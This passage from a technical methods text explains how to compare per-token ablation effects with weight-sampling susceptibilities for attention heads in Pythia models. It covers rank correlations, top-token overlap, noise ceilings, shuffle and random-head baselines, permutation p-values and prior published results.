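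Baker and colleagues checked stability by drawing 20,000 tokens from each dataset ten times. The loadings varied little, and they judged the components stable enough to interpret. But their per-token measurements covered only 160 passages per dataset, so each draw would include about 125 tokens from every passage. The check therefore shows that the choice of tokens within those passages made little difference, but not how much the components would change with different passages. Their three additional training runs are stronger evidence that the main patterns are not specific to one network, though they don't measure variation between documents either.

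A bootstrap over documents gives an approximate 95% interval for the alignment. From 160 passages, the researcher draws 160 at random with replacement, includes all the rows from each passage drawn, and uses the same selection for both tables. The researcher then repeats the clipping, standardization, centring and component analysis, and recalculates the alignment. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

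This interval does not include the sampling error in the susceptibilities, because every bootstrap table uses the same weight draws. With four chains, the researcher can calculate X from two of them and again from the other two, then measure the principal angles between the leading subspaces of the two results. If the average cos²θ is only 0.6, a similar value between X and the ablation table may be close to the best that such noisy estimates allow.

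## Rank correlations and overlap of top-ranked tokens

Principal components compare patterns that involve many heads. Testing whether one head's ablation deltas and susceptibilities rank the tokens in the same order requires comparing the head's two columns directly. Baker and colleagues compared the columns for two heads on two datasets using Pearson correlations, which a few extreme deltas can dominate. Rank correlations ignore the size of those extremes but depend heavily on the many tokens near zero. Overlap scores use only the top-ranked tokens.

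All the correlations below use susceptibilities with the sign reversed, so agreement gives a positive value.

### Spearman and Kendall correlation

The next table shows invented values for one head on five tokens.

| Token | Ablation delta | Susceptibility, sign reversed | Rank by delta | Rank by susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.90 | +0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | +0.40 | +2.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | +0.03 | +0.2 | 3 | 4 |
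| 4 | −0.01 | +0.4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | −0.20 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. Without ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a token's two ranks and n is the number of tokens. Here Σ d² is 4, so ρ is 0.8.

The Kendall correlation counts pairs of tokens. A pair is concordant if both columns put its two tokens in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs out of N,

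τ = (C − D) / N.

Eight of the ten pairs in the table are concordant, so Kendall's τ is 0.6. For weak relations, τ is typically about two thirds of Spearman's ρ, so a τ from one study is not comparable with a ρ from another.

The Pearson correlation of the original values is 0.40. If the largest delta were 5.00 instead of 1.90, the Pearson correlation would fall to 0.26, but both rank correlations would stay the same. Ranks are therefore useful for ablation deltas, whose columns usually contain a few very large values.

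However, ranks treat a difference of 0.0001 nats near zero like any other difference between tokens adjacent in rank. Suppose a head matters for only 1% of tokens, and both columns put those tokens at the top in the same order but order the other 99% at random. The Spearman correlation is only 0.03 and the Kendall correlation 0.02, even though the columns agree perfectly wherever the head matters. If the head matters for 10% of tokens, the values are 0.27 and 0.19.

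One remedy is to set every delta below a small threshold to zero. The tied tokens then share an average rank in the Spearman formula, and the Kendall formula becomes

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(N − T_A)(N − T_X)],

where T_A and T_X are the numbers of tied pairs in the two columns. In the 1% example, tying the other 99% of the deltas raises the Spearman correlation to 0.17 and the Kendall correlation to 0.14. They would reach 1 only if the same tokens also had tied susceptibilities. But there is no natural threshold for susceptibilities, because a value of zero means an average response and not the absence of one. It is best to report the share of tied deltas and the results for several thresholds, since a coefficient can change with the threshold even when the measurements do not.

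### The heads-by-heads table

A positive correlation for one head may arise because some tokens are sensitive to any disturbance, rather than because the two measurements agree about that head in particular. In that case, head P's deltas would also correlate with head Q's susceptibilities. To check this, the researcher correlates every ablation column with every susceptibility column. For Pythia-14M, this gives a 24 × 24 table of 576 correlations, with the 24 same-head correlations on the diagonal.

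A smaller invented table shows what can go wrong.

| Ablation deltas of | Susceptibilities of P | Susceptibilities of Q | Susceptibilities of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| R | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The diagonal averages 0.31 and the other cells average 0.29, so nearly all of the moderate correlation on the diagonal comes from something the heads share. Two useful summaries are the gap between these averages and the number of heads that match themselves better than they match any other head. If the tables were unrelated, each of the 24 heads would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching itself best, so about one would do so by luck.

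Ji and colleagues made a similar check. They had found a correlation of 0.51 between changes in a component's sensitivity to weight noise and changes in its ablation effect during training. When they paired each component with the ablation effect of a random other component, the median correlation was still 0.26. Gordon and colleagues compared each component's original susceptibilities only with the Gaussian version for the same component. Within each version, different components' susceptibilities were also correlated with one another, so these comparisons alone cannot show how much of the match was specific to each component.

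Centring the rows removes much of the shared response, but centring the susceptibilities also makes the covariances between each ablation column and all the susceptibility columns add up to zero. A positive value on the table's diagonal then makes the other cells in its row slightly negative on average, so small negative values there are not meaningful.

A head can also match a different head because the two work together. For example, a previous-token head supplies information to an induction head, so ablating the previous-token head may harm the same tokens that respond to changes in the induction head. When a head's best match is a different head, the researcher should check whether the two also correlate within the ablation table. If they do, the mismatch may reflect a shared circuit.

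### Baseline loss, token frequency and position

Properties of the tokens themselves can make two columns correlate. The most obvious is the baseline loss, the loss before any intervention. Ablation and small weight changes usually have little effect on the loss on tokens that the model predicts with near certainty. These tokens tend to rank below average in both columns, whichever head is involved, which adds a positive correlation to every cell of the heads-by-heads table.

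Ablation effects and susceptibilities need not rise steadily with baseline loss. When the model confidently predicts the wrong token, damaging the model can lower the loss, so these tokens may also rank low on both measures. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between susceptibility and baseline loss in the 3M-parameter model, but a relation that rises and then falls can distort the comparison even when the correlation is near zero.

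Frequent tokens can have an even larger effect. Single spaces made up 26% of Baker and colleagues' GitHub sample. The mean susceptibility of spaces was −1.49 for one layer-0 head (standard deviation 0.52) and −1.89 for another (standard deviation 0.73). For both heads, spaces contributed roughly ten times as much to the total negative susceptibility as any other token.

Suppose ablation also put every space at the top of a head's column, and that the two columns were otherwise unrelated. If p is the share of spaces, the Spearman correlation would be

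ρ = 3p(1 − p),

which is 0.58 for p = 0.26. The researcher would report a fairly strong correlation that showed only that both measurements separate spaces from everything else.

A token's position in the passage can also affect the correlation. Baker and colleagues found that average susceptibility generally rises with context length, most steeply in the six layer-1 heads that are not induction heads. Ablation deltas may also change with position, since heads have more context to use later in the passage. If both measurements change with position, that alone will make them correlate, positively or negatively.

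A partial rank correlation measures the relation that remains after controlling for such variables. The researcher converts both columns and all the control variables to ranks, uses linear regression to predict each column's ranks from the controls, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. With a single control z, the result is

ρ_AX·z = (ρ_AX − ρ_Az ρ_Xz) / √[(1 − ρ_Az²)(1 − ρ_Xz²)].

For example, if the two columns correlate at 0.30 with each other and each correlates at 0.50 with baseline loss, their partial correlation controlling for baseline loss is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07.

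Controls can greatly change a rank correlation in real data. Ji and colleagues correlated each component's sensitivity to weight changes with its ablation effect across checkpoints and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.59. The median fell to 0.15 after they controlled for the intact model's loss, the scale of the weights and the training step.

The regression removes only relations that are roughly linear in the ranks. A safer control for baseline loss is to divide the tokens into perhaps 20 bands by loss and rank them within each band. The strictest control for frequency is to compare only rows with the same next token y. Responses can still vary widely among these rows because they also depend on the context. In Baker and colleagues' arXiv sample, one head had positive susceptibilities for "to" as an ordinary word and negative ones for "to" inside LaTeX commands.

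Controlling for too many variables can remove the correlation being tested. Ji and colleagues also measured how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly. This measure tracked the ablation effect almost exactly (partial correlation 0.98). Adding it to the controls reduced the correlation between sensitivity to weight changes and ablation effect to 0.02, because it left almost no variation in the ablation effect to explain. Controlling for baseline loss causes a milder version of this problem, since a head that predicts a token well also lowers that token's loss. Researchers should therefore report the correlation both with and without the controls.

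### Overlap of top-ranked tokens

If a head matters for only a few tokens, comparing the top of each column is more informative than comparing all the ranks. Let T_A be the k tokens with the largest positive ablation deltas and T_X the k tokens with the most negative susceptibilities. If the sets share m tokens, their Jaccard overlap is

J = m / (2k − m).

The signs must match in this way because ranking both columns by absolute value would count a token as agreement even if ablation harmed its prediction and its susceptibility indicated suppression. The opposite ends of the columns, the most negative deltas and the most positive susceptibilities, need a separate score. That score is harder to interpret because a positive susceptibility can mean only that a token depends on the head less than average.

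Two unrelated sets of k tokens out of n share k²/n tokens on average. With n = 100,000 and k = 1,000, they share 10 tokens on average, which is a Jaccard overlap of 10/1,990, or about 0.005. If the rows were independent, the number shared by chance would usually be between 4 and 16. Even a Jaccard overlap of 0.05 means about 95 shared tokens, more than nine times the number expected by chance.

The choice of k strongly affects the score. The next table uses invented counts for 100,000 tokens.

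| k | Shared tokens | Expected by chance | Jaccard overlap | Shared ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 10 | 0.031 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 0.075 | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 25,500 | 25,000 | 0.342 | 1.02 |

The agreement between the columns is concentrated at the top, even though the Jaccard overlap rises steadily with k. The overlap expected by chance also rises with k, and the overlap of 0.342 is barely above its chance level of 0.333. Plotting the ratio of shared tokens to the number expected by chance over a range of k shows this and prevents a researcher from choosing the one k that gives the best result.

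The ratio cannot exceed n/k, which is 1,000 for k = 100 but only 2 for k = 50,000. At small k, it can also depend on a few tokens. The ratio of 50 in the first row comes from five tokens, which might all be repetitions of one word in a single document, so the researcher should count how many passages the shared tokens come from.

Frequent tokens also raise the chance level. Suppose the sample contains 5,000 closing brackets and both top-1,000 sets consist entirely of closing brackets. Even if the columns order the brackets independently, the sets will share 1,000 × 1,000 / 5,000 = 200 tokens, 20 times the simple chance level. To allow for this, the researcher calculates the expected overlap separately for each next token y and adds the results:

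E = Σ_y k_A(y) k_X(y) / n(y),

where n(y) is the number of rows with next token y, and k_A(y) and k_X(y) count how many of them are in each top set. An overlap well above E would mean that the tables agree about which brackets depend on the head, not just that the head affects brackets.

Different heads can have similar top sets. On a dataset of mathematics problems, Baker and colleagues list "is" and "be" among the most negative tokens for three layer-0 heads. A heads-by-heads table of overlaps would show whether each head's top tokens under ablation match its own top tokens by susceptibility better than those of other heads. Baker and colleagues also warn that extreme tokens may not be a good guide to what a head does, so a high overlap at small k does not imply that the two measurements agree about the head's ordinary function.

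### Groups of tokens

Gordon and colleagues found clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M. Averaging each head's ablation deltas over one of these clusters gives a profile of 24 numbers, one per head. If the cluster reflects a shared mechanism, its profile should differ from those of random groups of the same size.

The random groups must contain the same next tokens as the clusters they are compared with and have similar baseline losses. Many of the 510 clusters contain only one next token, and any group of closing brackets might have an unusual ablation profile just because it consists of brackets. The most informative comparisons are between clusters with the same next token. The token "00" forms one cluster as the minutes in a time such as 12:00 and another as part of a hexadecimal number. The slash has separate clusters for fractions, dates and file paths. If ablation profiles also distinguish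 these uses, token identity cannot explain the differences between them.

A cluster's ablation profile can be distinctive without resembling its susceptibility profile. The researcher can compare the two by correlating them across the 24 heads. A correlation of 0.3 for a single cluster is weak evidence, because the standard error is about 0.22 even if the heads are independent. With all 510 clusters, the researcher can count how many ablation profiles match their own cluster's susceptibility profile better than any other cluster's. If the profiles were unrelated, about one would do so by chance.

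Another test asks whether the members of a cluster are also close together in the ablation table. In Gordon and colleagues' network of neighbours, where closer token sequences have stronger links, the conductance of a set S measures how isolated it is:

Cond(S) = (weight of links leaving S) / (total link weight of the members of S).

This holds for sets with at most half of the total link weight. A low value means that most of a set's links stay inside it. Random sets had values close to 1 in the networks that Gordon and colleagues built from larger models' susceptibilities. The same calculation works with a network built from the rows of the ablation matrix. The comparison sets should again have the same next tokens, since those tokens alone could explain why a cluster's links stay inside it.

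A researcher can also run the clustering algorithm on both matrices and compare the results. The adjusted Rand index does this by counting pairs of tokens. Let S be the number of pairs that are in the same cluster in both results, and let P_A and P_X be the numbers of same-cluster pairs in each result. For n tokens, chance gives E = P_A P_X / [n(n − 1)/2] shared pairs, and the index is

ARI = (S − E) / [½(P_A + P_X) − E].

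The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For example, suppose clustering one matrix groups six tokens as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and clustering the other groups them as {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Then S = 4, P_X = 6, P_A = 7 and E = 2.8, so the index is 1.2/3.7, or 0.32. The two clusterings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%, but this share isn't corrected for chance. With hundreds of clusters, it would be close to 100% for almost any two clusterings, because most pairs of tokens are in different clusters in both.

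The 510 clusters have a mean size of 976, so they contain at most about 498,000 of the 780,000 token sequences. Treating the other 282,000 unclustered tokens as one cluster would add about 40 billion same-cluster pairs, while 510 clusters of average size contain only about 0.24 billion. The index would then mainly measure whether the same tokens are unclustered for both matrices. It is better to use only the tokens that belong to a cluster in both results, and to report how many there are.

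The algorithm also starts from randomly chosen tokens, so two runs on the same matrix may not give the same clusters. The index between two such runs indicates roughly how high the index between matrices could be. The index also falls if one matrix splits a cluster that the other keeps whole, even though the two results are compatible.

Matching clusters one at a time is a less strict test. Gordon and colleagues did this with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe a model's internal activity with only a few features active at a time. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled members. As a baseline, they measured how often each matched feature was active on 20 other random clusters, and for nearly all of them the rate was below 5%. To adapt the method, a researcher could look for an ablation cluster that contains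 most of a susceptibility cluster, then check how much of other susceptibility clusters it contains.

### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Even if the two measurements agreed perfectly, random error would keep their correlation below 1. The reliability of a column is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between tokens and not from random error. If R_A and R_X are the reliabilities of a head's two columns, then

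r_observed = r_true × √(R_A R_X).

The errors add variance to both columns but no covariance between them, so the observed correlation is smaller than the true one. The noise ceiling is the observed correlation when r_true = 1. With reliabilities of 0.9 for the deltas and 0.4 for the susceptibilities, it is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.5.

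To estimate the reliability of the susceptibilities, the researcher correlates a head's column from two SGLD chains with its column from the other two. If this correlation is r, the reliability of the average over all four chains is

R = 2r / (1 + r).

A correlation of 0.25 between the halves therefore gives a reliability of 0.4. Sampling 16 chains instead of four would raise the reliability to 0.73 and the noise ceiling to 0.81.

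The two halves must not share any random draws. If both used the same draws with all weights free to estimate the common term in Baker and colleagues' estimator, they would share the errors in that term, and the reliability would look too high. They should also use different batches of text to estimate the overall loss.

Resample ablation needs a similar check, with two independent sets of replacement texts. Zero ablation involves no random choices, so repeating it on the same texts gives the same deltas apart from rounding, and its reliability in this sense is close to 1. Repeating a measurement on new texts tests instead whether the finding holds for other inputs. Ji and colleagues did this for sensitivity to weight changes and found a rank correlation of 0.997 between two batches of inputs, but a high correlation between batches doesn't show how much the results depend on the draws of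 weights.

The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. This can fail because all chains start at the trained weights and will share an error if they do not move far enough away. Errors in the susceptibilities can also correlate with the ablation deltas, because both depend on the token gradients. Repeating the whole comparison with new chains shows how much the observed correlation varies because of these errors.

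The formula is exact for Pearson correlations but only approximate for ranks, and it is unstable when reliability is low. If the true reliability of the susceptibilities were 0.1 instead of 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.3 would imply perfect agreement. The researcher should therefore give an interval for the reliability and report both the corrected and uncorrected correlations. The formula does not apply to overlap scores, but the overlap between the top-k sets from the two halves of the chains is a rough guide.

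A partial correlation needs its own noise ceiling, because the controls remove true variance but leave the sampling error. Suppose the susceptibilities have a reliability of 0.4, and token frequency and position explain 30% of their variance. True variance then falls from 40% to 10% of the original total while error stays at 60%, so the reliability falls to 10/70, or 0.14. Even if the reliability of the deltas stays at 0.9, the ceiling falls from 0.6 to 0.36.

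## Shuffled-token and random-component baselines

A researcher needs a null baseline as well as the noise ceiling. The null baseline is the score the comparison gives after the researcher destroys the link being tested. Shuffling tokens destroys links between rows, while relabelling or replacing heads destroys links between columns. Every baseline leaves some other link intact, so beating one supports only a specific claim, not agreement in general.

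### Why the number of tokens misleads

If two columns are unrelated and their n rows are independent, the standard error of their correlation is about 1/√n. With 163,680 rows this is 0.0025, so a correlation of 0.01 is about four standard errors from zero. Under these assumptions, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about once in 20,000 tries.

But the 163,680 tokens come from 160 passages of 1,023 scored tokens each. Suppose any two ablation deltas from the same passage correlate at r_A, and any two susceptibilities from the same passage correlate at r_X. The variance of the correlation between the two columns then grows by a factor of about

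1 + 1,022 × r_A × r_X.

If r_A and r_X are both 0.1, the factor is 11.2 and the standard error rises to 0.0083, so the correlation of 0.01 is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Because the formula contains the product of r_A and r_X, dependence in just one of the columns does not increase the standard error.

Adding passages helps more than lengthening them. Scoring 255 tokens in each of 640 passages gives almost the same number of rows but reduces the factor from 11.2 to 3.5.

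### Shuffling the tokens

A full shuffle randomly reassigns the rows of the susceptibility matrix to token sequences and leaves the ablation matrix unchanged. Each row moves as a unit, so each head's distribution of values and the correlations between heads stay the same, which also leaves the principal component loadings unchanged. A token shuffle therefore can't test the cosine between two loading vectors, but it can test score correlations, rank correlations and overlaps of top-ranked tokens.

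A correlation can easily exceed the full-shuffle baseline, and doing so supports only a weak claim. Gordon and colleagues found that tokens made of spaces and line breaks separate from other tokens in the susceptibilities of all six Pythia models they studied. If ablation also separates these tokens, the two tables will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. In the earlier example, a shared response to spaces alone gave a Spearman correlation of 0.58, which a full shuffle reduces to about zero.

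A within-token shuffle swaps only rows with the same next token y. Each space then receives the values of another space, so the correlation in the example stays at 0.58 after shuffling. An unshuffled correlation above that level shows that the tables also agree on differences between contexts with the same next token. Gordon and colleagues found separate clusters for the opening bracket of a function call and the opening bracket of a multiple-choice option. The within-token shuffle tests whether ablation deltas track such distinctions.

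If a token occurs only once in the sample, a restricted shuffle cannot move its rows, so they stay correctly matched and raise the baseline towards the real score. The researcher should leave such rows out of both the real and the shuffled scores and report how many rows remain.

The researcher can also restrict swaps to rows with similar baseline loss and position. With 20 bands of loss and eight of position, the 163,680 rows fall into 160 cells of 1,023 rows on average. Agreement above this baseline cannot come only from both tables separating easy tokens from hard ones or early positions from late ones, although differences within a band could still contribute. Also requiring the same next token is often too strict, because a token that occurs 160 times in the sample would average only one occurrence per cell.

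None of these shuffles accounts for dependence between tokens in the same passage. They scatter the tokens of a passage, so the shuffled scores vary less than scores from real passages would, and chance results look significant. The remedy is to pair each passage's ablation rows with another passage's susceptibility rows, keeping the rows in order. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability, as opposed to within-block exchangeability, which allows swaps only inside a block. *Multi-level block permutation* reports that shuffling by blocks controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on each other. Shuffling by blocks also loses some power to detect real effects, because fewer arrangements are possible.

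Exchanging passages keeps each token's position but breaks the match between next tokens, so the result may again reflect only the difference between spaces and other tokens. If the sample mixes code with prose, the result may also reflect the difference between code and prose, unless the researcher exchanges passages only within the same type of text.

A researcher can test for agreement about contexts, while allowing for dependence, by removing the effect of token identity before shuffling the passages. In each column, the researcher replaces every value with its rank among the rows with the same next token, rescaled to run from −½ to ½. All tokens then have the same average and nearly the same spread, so differences between tokens can no longer produce a correlation between the columns. The researcher then shuffles whole passages as before. Rare tokens need to be left out, because a rank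 among two or three rows carries little information.

### Permuting the head labels

To test whether the same heads are responsible in both matrices, the researcher permutes the head labels of one matrix and keeps the tokens in place. The score might be the average correlation on the diagonal of the heads-by-heads table.

For example, the heads P, Q and R in the earlier invented table can be labelled in six ways. The correct labels give an average diagonal correlation of 0.31, and the average over all six labellings is 0.30. Swapping the labels of Q and R also gives 0.31, so two of the six labellings, including the correct one, reach that value. The table therefore provides no evidence that the heads match individually.

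The 24 heads of Pythia-14M can be labelled in about 6 × 10²³ ways, and a random sample of these labellings is enough. But free permutation mixes heads from different layers, so the correct labelling could score best just because both tables separate early layers from late ones. Permuting only within layers removes this advantage and still leaves 24⁶, or about 191 million, labellings. If the tables agreed about layers but not about individual heads, each head would have a 1 in 4 chance of being its own best match, so the number of matches expected by chance would be six out of 24, instead of the one expected under free permutation.

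The same method works for principal components. The researcher permutes the entries of one loading vector and recalculates its cosine with the other. If neither table has centred rows, both first components may have positive loadings on every head. The cosine then stays high under permutation, so its high value is not evidence of head-by-head agreement between the two components.

### Chance alignment of random directions

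A simpler baseline compares random directions. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives the distribution of the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions. (This is Richard Zhe Wang, who is not one of the Timaeus researchers.) The cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, and its average absolute value is

E|cos θ| = Γ(d/2) / [√π Γ((d + 1)/2)] ≈ √(2/(πd)),

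where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For k-dimensional subspaces, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is k/d, because a random unit vector has on average k/d of its squared length in any given k-dimensional subspace.

Row centring removes one dimension from each table, and centring separately within each of the six layers removes six. The next table lists the chance values for 24 heads.

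| Preparation | Dimensions | Mean absolute cosine, single directions | Mean squared cosine, three-dimensional subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No row centring | 24 | 0.165 | 0.125 |
| Rows centred | 23 | 0.168 | 0.130 |
| Rows centred within each layer | 18 | 0.191 | 0.167 |

These are averages, and individual results vary widely. In 23 dimensions, about one random pair of directions in 20 has an absolute cosine above 0.40. The mean squared cosine between random three-dimensional subspaces has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Choosing the best match raises the chance level. If a researcher compares three components of one table with three of the other, the largest of the nine absolute cosines would typically be about 0.37 for random directions.

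Random directions are a weak baseline for a trained network. Wang measured how well the directions that one head writes to the residual stream align with those that a later head uses as input, and compared the results with randomly rotated directions. In seven trained models, between 70% and 89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, some above it and others below. Because so many pairs differed from chance, Wang selected the strongest connections by comparing each pair with others of the same kind, separated by the same number of layers. Permuting head labels provides a similar baseline for the two matrices, because it uses loadings that the tables contain.

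### Random weights and untrained networks

The baselines so far rearrange existing columns. To test whether a head is a meaningful unit, a researcher can compute new columns for random sets of weights, each with as many weights from each type of matrix as a head has. As with a real head, zeroing the set's output weights gives ablation deltas, and sampling all its weights gives susceptibilities. If these columns agree as well as those of real heads, the agreement comes from disturbing weights in that part of the network and is little evidence about heads.

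The random weights should come from the same layer as the head under test, but not from the head itself. If they were drawn from a whole layer of Pythia-14M, a quarter of them would on average belong to that head. The other three heads together have enough weights to supply a separate set. Interventions on the same number of weights can do different amounts of damage, so the researcher should also report how much each one raises the overall loss. Every random set needs its own sampling chains, so using one set per head doubles the compute needed for sampling.

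An untrained checkpoint has the same architecture and tokenizer as the trained one and can process the same text, but it has learned nothing. Any agreement between its two matrices must therefore come from those shared features or from the measurement procedure. In the untrained networks that Wang tested, alignment between weights was close to chance, with only 2% to 3% of head pairs more than two standard deviations above it and a similar share that far below.

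An untrained network is far from a minimum of the loss, so its susceptibilities depend on the token gradients, as ablation deltas do. The tables of ablation deltas and susceptibilities could therefore correlate before training, positively or negatively, because of a shared dependence that matters much less after training. A high correlation at step 0 would be a warning about the procedure, but it could not simply be subtracted from the trained model's correlation.

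The researcher should also check that the checkpoint is untrained. Wang found that the public files labelled step 0 and step 16,000 for Pythia-2.8B contain the weights of the finished model. An untrained model has an average loss near 10.8 nats, about the same as uniform guessing.

### A group of 443 heads in Pythia-2.8B

Wang's ablation experiments show how much a result can depend on the choice of control. Wang linked heads whose weights aligned unusually well, divided the resulting network into communities, and selected the community with the most induction heads. In Pythia-2.8B, this community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including four of the five strongest induction heads.

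To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the repeat. The intact model's losses were 12.78 and 0.41 nats, a gain of 12.37. After mean ablation of the whole community, they were 12.68 and 12.31, a gain of 0.37.

| Ablated heads in Pythia-2.8B | Share of the induction gain destroyed |
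|---|---|
| The 443-head community | 97.1% |
| 443 heads from outside the community (median of five sets) | 2.9% |
| 443 heads with the same number in each layer (median of five sets) | 90.5% |
| The five strongest induction heads | 41.3% |
| The community without its four induction heads | 96.9% |

The community looks highly specific when compared only with the size-matched control, but hardly more important than any other group in the same layers when compared only with the layer-matched control. This is because the layer-matched sets overlapped with the community. In 17 layers the community held more than half of the heads, which left too few others to choose from, so Wang had to fill the shortfall with 222 of the community's own heads.

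Those shared heads probably caused most of the damage. Only 581 heads lie outside the community, so each size-matched set removed about three quarters of them and still had little effect. The outside heads in the layer-matched sets are therefore unlikely to account for the 90.5%. This result also suggests that removing about half of the community stops most of the copying. The experiment supports the claim that the community contains what the model needs for copying, but not that all 443 heads are necessary.

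The size-matched sets also provide less independent evidence than five separate controls would. Two random sets of 443 heads from the same 581 share about 338 on average, so their results will tend to be similar, and the spread between them understates how much other kinds of control might vary.

Layers can matter even without such a large overlap. In Pythia-160M, ablating a community of 25 heads destroyed 86.2% of the gain. Ablating layer-matched controls destroyed 27.4%, about four times the 6.9% for controls matched only by size. A control group should therefore have the same number of heads in each layer as the test group and share no heads with it. If the test group is too large for that, a smaller group is easier to test than the full group with an overlapping control. For a single head, any other head in its layer can serve as the control.

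The median of a few controls can hide one with a much larger effect. In GPT-2, which has 144 heads, Wang ablated 24 heads that belonged to the community but were neither induction heads nor its main previous-token head. This removed 13.5% of the gain. The median for five control sets was 5.6%, but ablating one of them removed 36.1%.

### Permutation p-values

After choosing a baseline, the researcher calculates the score for the real data and for m random shuffles. If b of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

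p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

The p-value should be (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that do at least as well as the real data. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why b/m is wrong. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores, so each value of b from 0 to m has probability 1/(m + 1). With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a researcher using b/m would reject the null hypothesis when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. A researcher using (b + 1)/(m + 1) would reject it only when b is 0, which happens by chance with probability 1/21, or 4.8%.

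The error is worse with many tests, because b/m can be exactly zero and no correction can raise a p-value of zero. Testing each of 510 clusters for each of 24 heads gives 12,240 tests. With 1,000 shuffles per test, about 12 would have b = 0 even if the tables were unrelated.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula is exact when the shuffles all produce different arrangements, none equivalent to the original. Ordinary random shuffles can repeat, which makes the formula slightly conservative, but repeats are too rare to matter with 160 passages to rearrange. If there are only a few possible arrangements, it is better to try them all.

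The number of controls also limits how strong the evidence can be. Xu tested a group of five heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B, an open model similar in size to Pythia-1B. On repeated sequences, removing the group raised the loss by 1.85 nats. Removing five random sets from the same layer raised it by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69, so the group was 1.8 standard deviations above the controls. On natural text, the group was 36 standard deviations above the controls, but only because the five controls barely differed. In both tests, no control did as much damage as the chosen group, so both have a permutation p-value of 1/6, or 0.17. The layer's 11 other heads can form 462 sets of five, and testing all of them could have given a p-value as low as 0.002.

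### Testing many heads

If a researcher tests 24 heads at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 71%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by 24, so no head can reach 0.05 with fewer than 479 shuffles. The correction can also be too strict when the heads behave alike, as they do before row centring.

A maximum-statistic correction takes these similarities into account. The researcher applies each of 999 shuffles to all the heads at once, calculates the 24 correlations, and keeps only the largest. If b of the 999 maxima are at least as large as head P's real correlation, the corrected p-value for head P is (b + 1)/1,000. For example, if head P's own shuffled correlation reaches its real value in three shuffles, its uncorrected p-value is 0.004. If the largest correlation among all the heads reaches that value in 41 shuffles, the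 corrected p-value is 0.042.

The heads may have different baselines, particularly under a within-token shuffle, where the average shuffled correlation is often above zero. Before taking the maximum across heads, the researcher should subtract each head's average shuffled correlation and divide by the standard deviation of its shuffled correlations. Otherwise, a few heads with high or noisy baselines would set the threshold for all the others. If the researcher tries several values of k for the top-ranked tokens, or several ways of clipping the deltas, the maximum should include those results too.

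A low p-value supports only the claim the baseline was designed to test. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many expert subnetworks, Xu clustered heads separately for inputs that used different experts. The clusters matched known types of head 3.05 standard deviations better than clusters from random divisions of the inputs. But removing the group of heads found this way improved the model's predictions. The grouping was statistically significant, but the experiment gave no evidence that the heads worked together to help the model.

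The next table gives the baseline that each kind of claim about the two matrices must beat.

| Claim | Baseline it must beat |
|---|---|
| The tables share some information about tokens | Whole passages exchanged within the same type of text |
| They agree about contexts, not just token identity | Whole passages exchanged after ranking values within each next token |
| Their agreement does not come only from token difficulty or position | Rows swapped within bands of loss and position, with an allowance for dependence within passages |
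| The same heads match across the tables | Head labels permuted within layers |
| Two components have similar loadings | Permuted loadings, and at least the chance cosine for random directions |
| The agreement is specific to heads as units | Equal-sized random sets of weights from other heads in the layer |
| A group of heads carries a function | Random groups of the same size, with the same number of heads per layer and no overlap |
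| The agreement results from training | A verified untrained checkpoint |
| A particular head agrees, after many were tested | The largest score over all heads in each shuffle |

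## What the published comparisons have found

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two matrices for a Pythia model, although a forum post or review comment could contain one. The most likely place to find one was Gordon and colleagues' clustering study of Pythia-14M (ICML 2026). In the abstract, they compare their clusters with sparse autoencoder features and don't mention ablations.

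Readers cannot assemble the comparison from separate papers either. Rivière and Trott ablated heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M, individually and in combination, at every checkpoint they studied. But they scored each ablation by how well the model predicted human judgments about ambiguous nouns, which gives one value per checkpoint rather than one per token.

Baker and colleagues ran the only known direct test, a small one on the 3-million-parameter transformer. They found almost no relation between the two measurements, although the same paper contains good evidence that the measurements agree about what whole heads do.

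### The direct test

Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with its ablation delta under zero ablation for two heads, 0:0 and 1:2. The labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero. They used two datasets, GitHub code and DM Mathematics (problems built from templates). For each combination of head and dataset, they drew a density plot and printed the Pearson correlation on it. They describe the correlations as negligible and take this to show that susceptibilities are not redundant with ablations.

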